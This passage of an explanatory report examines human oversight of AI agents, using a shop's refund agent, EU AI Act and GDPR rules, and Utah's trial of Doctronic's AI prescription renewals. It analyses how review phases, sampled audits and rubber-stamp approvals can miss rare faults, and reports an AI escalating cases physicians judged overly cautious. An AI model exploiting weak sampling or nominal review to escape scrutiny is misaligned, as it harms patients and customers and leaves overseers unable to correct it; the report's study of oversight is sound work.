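The shop should name a person on call and a substitute for every hour that the agent can pay refunds. It also has to set a response time, because with an hourly cap of $6,000, a fault that nobody stops for two hours could cost $12,000. If the shop can't afford that, it needs a faster response, a lower cap at night or an automatic stop. The person on call must be able to stop the agent without asking a manager, and to see which payments have gone out, which are pending and what triggered the alert.

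Staff also have to remain able to decide refunds themselves. The weekly audit can help if the auditor decides each case before seeing what the agent did. Splitting the 210 cases among three people would give each of them 70 decisions a week, which would take a little over two hours. The shop could also switch the agent off for an afternoon twice a year and have staff handle every request. That would test whether they still have working logins, know the current policy and can keep up. Three people could handle only about 540 requests a day, so the shop would still need to borrow staff or decide in advance which customers could wait.

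### Where EU law may require a person

The law may require human oversight even when an agent performs well. The EU's AI Act requires it for systems it classes as high-risk. *Article 14*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires developers to design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The overseers must be able to stop the system and to disregard, override or reverse its output. They must also be able to understand its limits and stay aware of automation bias, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

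Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve every action. A company could probably comply by monitoring the agent and keeping the power to stop it and reverse its decisions, if these measures worked in practice. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a watchlist. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with narrow exemptions in areas such as policing and border control.

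These rules don't apply yet. The high-risk rules for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III were due to take effect in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027. The rules for systems covered by Annex I, which concerns regulated products, now take effect on 2 August 2028. The amendment left Article 14 unchanged and provides for European Commission guidelines on how to apply that article.

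According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), Annex III includes recruitment, credit checks, and risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. Annex I covers products such as medical devices, toys and lifts. An ordinary refund agent doesn't seem to fit either list, but an agent that screens job applicants clearly falls under Annex III. Legal 500 adds that a high-risk system already in use before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems for public authorities have a separate deadline. An agent that regularly gets new models and tools may well change enough to be covered.

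A company can't avoid the high-risk rules by adding a reviewer. The European Commission (2026) published non-binding draft guidelines in May 2026. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, they treat human involvement as irrelevant to whether a system is high-risk, because it doesn't change what the system is for. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that organisations using high-risk systems must also ensure that the people overseeing them are competent.

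Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on people. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian employees in Brussels, describes the current rule as a general ban with exceptions, such as when the decision is necessary for a contract or the person has given explicit consent. Under both exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

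Refusing a $60 refund probably isn't significant enough for Article 22 to apply. Refusing a loan is, and closing a customer's account for suspected fraud might be. Article 22 probably still applies to such decisions if a reviewer approves every proposal without looking at it.

The Commission has proposed turning the ban in Article 22 into a permission with conditions, according to the digital rights group EDRi (2026). A company could then treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that an early draft from the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to drop the change to Article 22.

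The Council of the EU announced its agreed position on the wider package on 21 October (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). That position isn't law, and the Council still has to negotiate with the European Parliament, which had not yet adopted its own position according to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*, so companies should plan around the current wording of Article 22.

### Who answers for an error

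Suppose Ana approves a $190 refund to a thief, and the log records her name. If the shop had given her all 1,000 requests to approve in a six-hour shift, she would have had less than 22 seconds for each, when a proper review takes two minutes. Blaming her would be unfair because the shop had made a proper review impossible, and disciplining her would not prevent the next bad refund.

It is fair to hold a reviewer responsible for a decision only if they had the time and evidence to judge it and the authority to refuse. Otherwise, whoever set up or approved the arrangement is mainly responsible. This is easier to establish if the company keeps a record. Hsu and colleagues want each agent's documentation to name an accountable owner, who signs the claims about the agent. In the shop, the head of customer service would be responsible for promoting a skill without enough evidence, and the developers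 for a spending limit that didn't work.

The shop as a whole still has to put things right for its customers. It shouldn't be able to refuse a customer's valid claim because the agent made the decision, or because a supplier built the model. Whether it can recover its losses from the supplier will depend on their contract and on national law.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang point out that an agent that needs only a simple approval may be about as risky as one that needs none. If Ana's logs show that she approves everything within seconds, the shop should either give her fewer cases and more time, or treat the skill as running without review, as Hsu and colleagues propose for banks. In the second case, the skill would have to pass the promotion rule, and someone other than Ana would have to sign for it.

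## Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals

Utah has a written plan for gradually reducing human review of an agent whose mistakes could injure someone. Since January 2026, people in the state have been able to ask an AI system from Doctronic, a health technology company, to renew their prescriptions. Under the plan, physicians at first approve every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy, then review renewals after they are sent, and eventually check only a sample.

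The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Despite its title, this is the version the state and the company signed in October 2025.

### What the system can renew

The system can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't start a new medicine, change a dose or renew a controlled substance, such as an opioid. The agreement lists 192 permitted medicines, mostly for common conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The state has since removed flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, and butalbital, a headache drug, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

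A request goes through these steps:

1. The patient creates an account and proves their identity through an outside verification service.
2. The patient uploads a photo of the pill bottle or an old prescription label. The software matches the name and reads the medicine and dose. If it can't, the request ends there.
3. The system looks up the patient in Surescripts, a national network of prescription records. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it escalates the case to a clinician.
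4. The system asks what the medicine is for, whether it works, and about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illness and laboratory tests.
5. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, the system approves the renewal. Otherwise it escalates the case to a physician.

Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program* adds that the company checks for dangerous drug combinations against a commercial database. The patient can ask for a physician at any point. In every phase, pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and can refer it to a physician.

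### The three phases

Part 3C of the agreement's Schedule B sets out how physicians' review changes:

| Phase | Patients, as first agreed | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every decision, before the prescription goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month, with a separate analysis of escalated cases every quarter |

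In January, Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) and Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reported that physicians would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine during phase one. The signed agreement set the number at 250 patients in total, but the state later changed the agreement to match the reports. Each group of medicines now moves to phase two separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the state's approval. Doctronic may have been using the stricter count before it was in the contract.

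The agreement sorts its medicines into nine classes. If reviews are counted separately for each class, physicians will have to review at least 2,250 prescriptions before the whole list reaches phase two.

Accounts of phase two also conflict. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes it as a check of 10% of cases, which fits phase three. The agreement requires physicians to review every phase-two decision afterward, and the state's published list of changes doesn't alter that. If physicians reviewed the decisions for all 1,000 patients and found no dangerous renewals, the 3/n rule would put the upper limit on the rate of dangerous renewals at 0.3%, compared with 3% if they reviewed only a 10% sample.

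Part 3C lists three measures for phase one: how many requests the AI approves, how often physicians agree with it, and how often the prescription reaches the pharmacy. It sets no minimum for any of them. State officials can refuse to approve phase two if the results are poor, but they can decide what counts as poor after seeing the results.

Utah's newer trials have stricter requirements. For AI systems that choose a treatment, such as one from Nolla Health that prescribes acne creams, the state requires at least 95% agreement with physicians. The system must also never have missed a "hard stop", a rule that requires it to hand the case to a person. The system returns to full physician review after a severe adverse event.

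### The first five months

The state published results in May. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. The first physician agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, about the rest. Either the first physician or a second one found 97% of the recommended renewals appropriate. Physicians judged 31% of the escalations overly cautious.

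Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small but gives no number of cases, which makes it impossible to calculate how uncertain these percentages are. For a sense of scale, this is what they would mean if there had been 250 cases:

| Result | Share | Cases out of 250 |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 72% of all cases | 180 |
| First physician agreed | 91% of recommended renewals | 164 |
| First or second physician agreed | 97% of recommended renewals | 175 |
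| AI escalated the case | 28% of all cases | 70 |
| Physician found the escalation overly cautious | 31% of escalations | 22 |

With these numbers, the range around the 91% would be roughly 86% to 94%, and there would be about five renewals that neither physician found appropriate based on the information available.

The 97% agreement rate is generous because the second physician reviewed only renewals that the first had questioned, which could only raise the rate. If second physicians had also reviewed the renewals that the first approved, and had questioned 9% of them, both physicians would have approved only about 83% of renewals. A pass mark needs to define agreement, because under the 95% mark from the newer trials, this system would fail on the first physician's judgment but pass on the combined figure.

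Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the AI's renewal decisions. Utah has begun an independent evaluation, but the state's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for its medical board, reports no findings from it. According to the slides, reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. This is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the decisions were correct. Utah's agreement with Doctronic also doesn't require testing the physicians with deliberately inserted errors, which would show how many bad renewals they catch.

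The physicians also judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. For example, a hospital may have told a patient last month to stop taking a blood pressure drug because of failing kidneys, but the pharmacy record may still show the prescription as active. If the patient doesn't mention the hospital stay, the AI and both physicians could approve the renewal.

After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated none of the disagreements between the AI and a physician above "minor-to-moderate" risk. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses, though the office judged that the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office didn't yet have robust evidence of benefits.

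These results are more relevant than the figure that accompanied the launch. A state spokesperson told Axios that the AI's recommendations had matched doctors' in more than 99% of cases. The agreement cites a similar figure, 99.2%, from a study of 500 urgent-care consultations. Doctronic's founders co-wrote the study, in which the AI's leading diagnosis matched the doctor's in 81% of cases. The study provides little evidence about renewals, because treating a new complaint is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a drug they have taken for years.

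### The medical board's objection

On 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) strongly recommended that the state suspend the trial immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It argued that every renewal needs a fresh clinical assessment, because doses may need adjusting and new side effects or drug interactions may have appeared. Without that assessment, a patient could stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

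The state refused the next day, in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). It noted that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter, and that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch. It mainly argued that the trial already met the standard of care because a licensed physician was still reviewing every renewal. This is reasonable for phase one, but the board's concern applies mostly to the later phases, when nobody will review a renewal before it takes effect.

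The state's best argument for those phases is that ordinary renewals may not get much scrutiny either. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) describes clinicians working through queues of refill requests with little individual review. Pharmacists in Utah can already give an emergency refill without the prescriber's approval. The memo also cites an estimate that 125,000 Americans a year die because patients don't take their medicines as prescribed, so making renewals harder to get can also harm patients.

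But by the memo's own account, missing records matter most in long-term illness, which is what Doctronic's system handles. A local pharmacist may know the patient and an emergency doctor can examine them, whereas the AI works from the patient's answers and the pharmacy record.

The office considered requiring access to a patient's full health record for renewal. It instead recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or have a free video appointment, and ask those who declined why. A strict requirement could shut out many of the people the trial is meant to help, since by one estimate 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider.

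The memo proposed further requirements for some higher-risk drugs. Before renewing blood thinners such as apixaban and rivaroxaban, the system would have to ask about bleeding, recent decline in neurological function and planned surgery, and escalate any worrying answer. Patients would also need current laboratory results on file and regular visits to a physician. The laboratory requirement is hard to reconcile with the memo's claim that the list already excludes drugs requiring routine laboratory monitoring.

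Continued criticism has changed how the state runs its trials. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight. The state and the board now have a joint working group. In October, the state said it would bring in outside evaluators for its trials, according to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026). Nolla Health met the board before starting its trial, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the company's reviews, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026).

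### The rules Utah waived

Utah normally allows only licensed professionals to authorise a renewal. Under Schedule A of the agreement, the state's licensing division doesn't enforce that rule against Doctronic's AI, as long as the company keeps to the agreed terms. The division also waived parts of the state's telehealth rules.

Each renewal still carries a licensed physician's name, which the state presents as a way to keep somebody accountable. But Schedule A protects that physician from licensing penalties for merely being the named prescriber. This seems fair to a physician who never saw the renewal, though it means the name provides less accountability than patients might assume.

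Patients can still sue. Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. In its May memo, the office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and exempting renewals from the cap. The state's slides for the medical board list changes to the terms among the improvements to the trial.

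The federal position remains unsettled, because a state can't waive federal law. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that, technically, neither state nor federal law lets AI programs handle prescriptions. It also reported that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices, had signalled it didn't plan to intervene. In January, the agency had declined to comment and said the matter was outside its remit, according to Becker's Hospital Review. Lowell Schiller, a former FDA chief counsel, said the agency might leave the matter to the states or eventually require the technology to comply.

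*The AI Doctor Will See You Now* (2026), a November analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, advises companies that FDA device rules and federal limits on prescribing may apply alongside state law. Companies in other states therefore can't rely on Utah's waiver to settle whether an AI may renew prescriptions.

### The trial's present phase

In August, seven months after the launch, the trial was still in phase one. Its initial term ended in October. According to the state's FAQ, renewal is not automatic, and the office decides whether to extend the trial. HealthDay reported in November that the state had kept the programme. Neither the FAQ nor HealthDay says that phase two has begun.

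The slow progress may be a good sign, since the original agreement would have allowed the company to move on after 250 patients. It also means that the results so far come from a period when a physician had to approve every renewal, so they don't show what happens when the AI sends prescriptions to pharmacies by itself.

### What 250 patients can show

Reviewing 250 patients is enough to find common faults. If the system mishandled one request in 100, the 250 would have a 92% chance of including at least one example, though a physician would still have to recognise it. If the system often misread labels or failed to ask about allergies, the reviewers should have noticed.

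The first 250 patients are far too few to reliably detect rare harms. As with the shop's 250 clean refunds, a perfect record would rule out only error rates above 1.2%. A dangerous mistake that happens once in 10,000 renewals has a 2.5% chance of appearing among them, and about a 12% chance of appearing by the end of phase two.

The first 250 patients would also be spread across 192 medicines, an average of about 1.3 patients per medicine. Popular drugs would account for most of the patients, and some drugs might not appear at all. Counting 250 prescriptions separately for each drug class helps considerably but doesn't solve the problem. The blood-thinner class contains five medicines, including aspirin. If most of the 250 prescriptions in that class were for aspirin, they would provide little evidence about rivaroxaban, and less about its use in someone with failing kidneys. Some patients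 also renew several prescriptions, so 250 prescriptions may come from far fewer than 250 people.

A renewal can look correct when a physician reviews it and still contribute to a fall or a bleed two months later. The agreement requires Doctronic to report any harm it becomes aware of, but not to follow up with every patient, and a patient who goes to hospital may never tell the company. A better test would check hospital and pharmacy records several months later and compare Doctronic's patients with similar people who renewed in the usual way.

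Phase three's monthly samples, like the shop's weekly audits, would be slow to reveal a rare fault. If the system handled 1,000 renewals a month, a fault affecting one of them would have a 5–10% chance of appearing in that month's sample.

Doctronic may change the system in the meantime. Adam Oskowitz, one of its founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, because physicians found many of its escalations too cautious. The state's office has said it is in no hurry to do that. The AI would then approve cases it used to send to physicians, and its record of approvals provides the least evidence about those cases. Under Part 3C, the count doesn't restart when the system changes, though it probably should.

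Hard limits could prevent some of the rarest and worst mistakes. For example, software could block any renewal of rivaroxaban without a recent kidney test on file. But that rule requires laboratory results, which a pharmacy record doesn't contain, so a patient who chose not to share their health record would have to get the test or see a physician before the AI could renew the drug.
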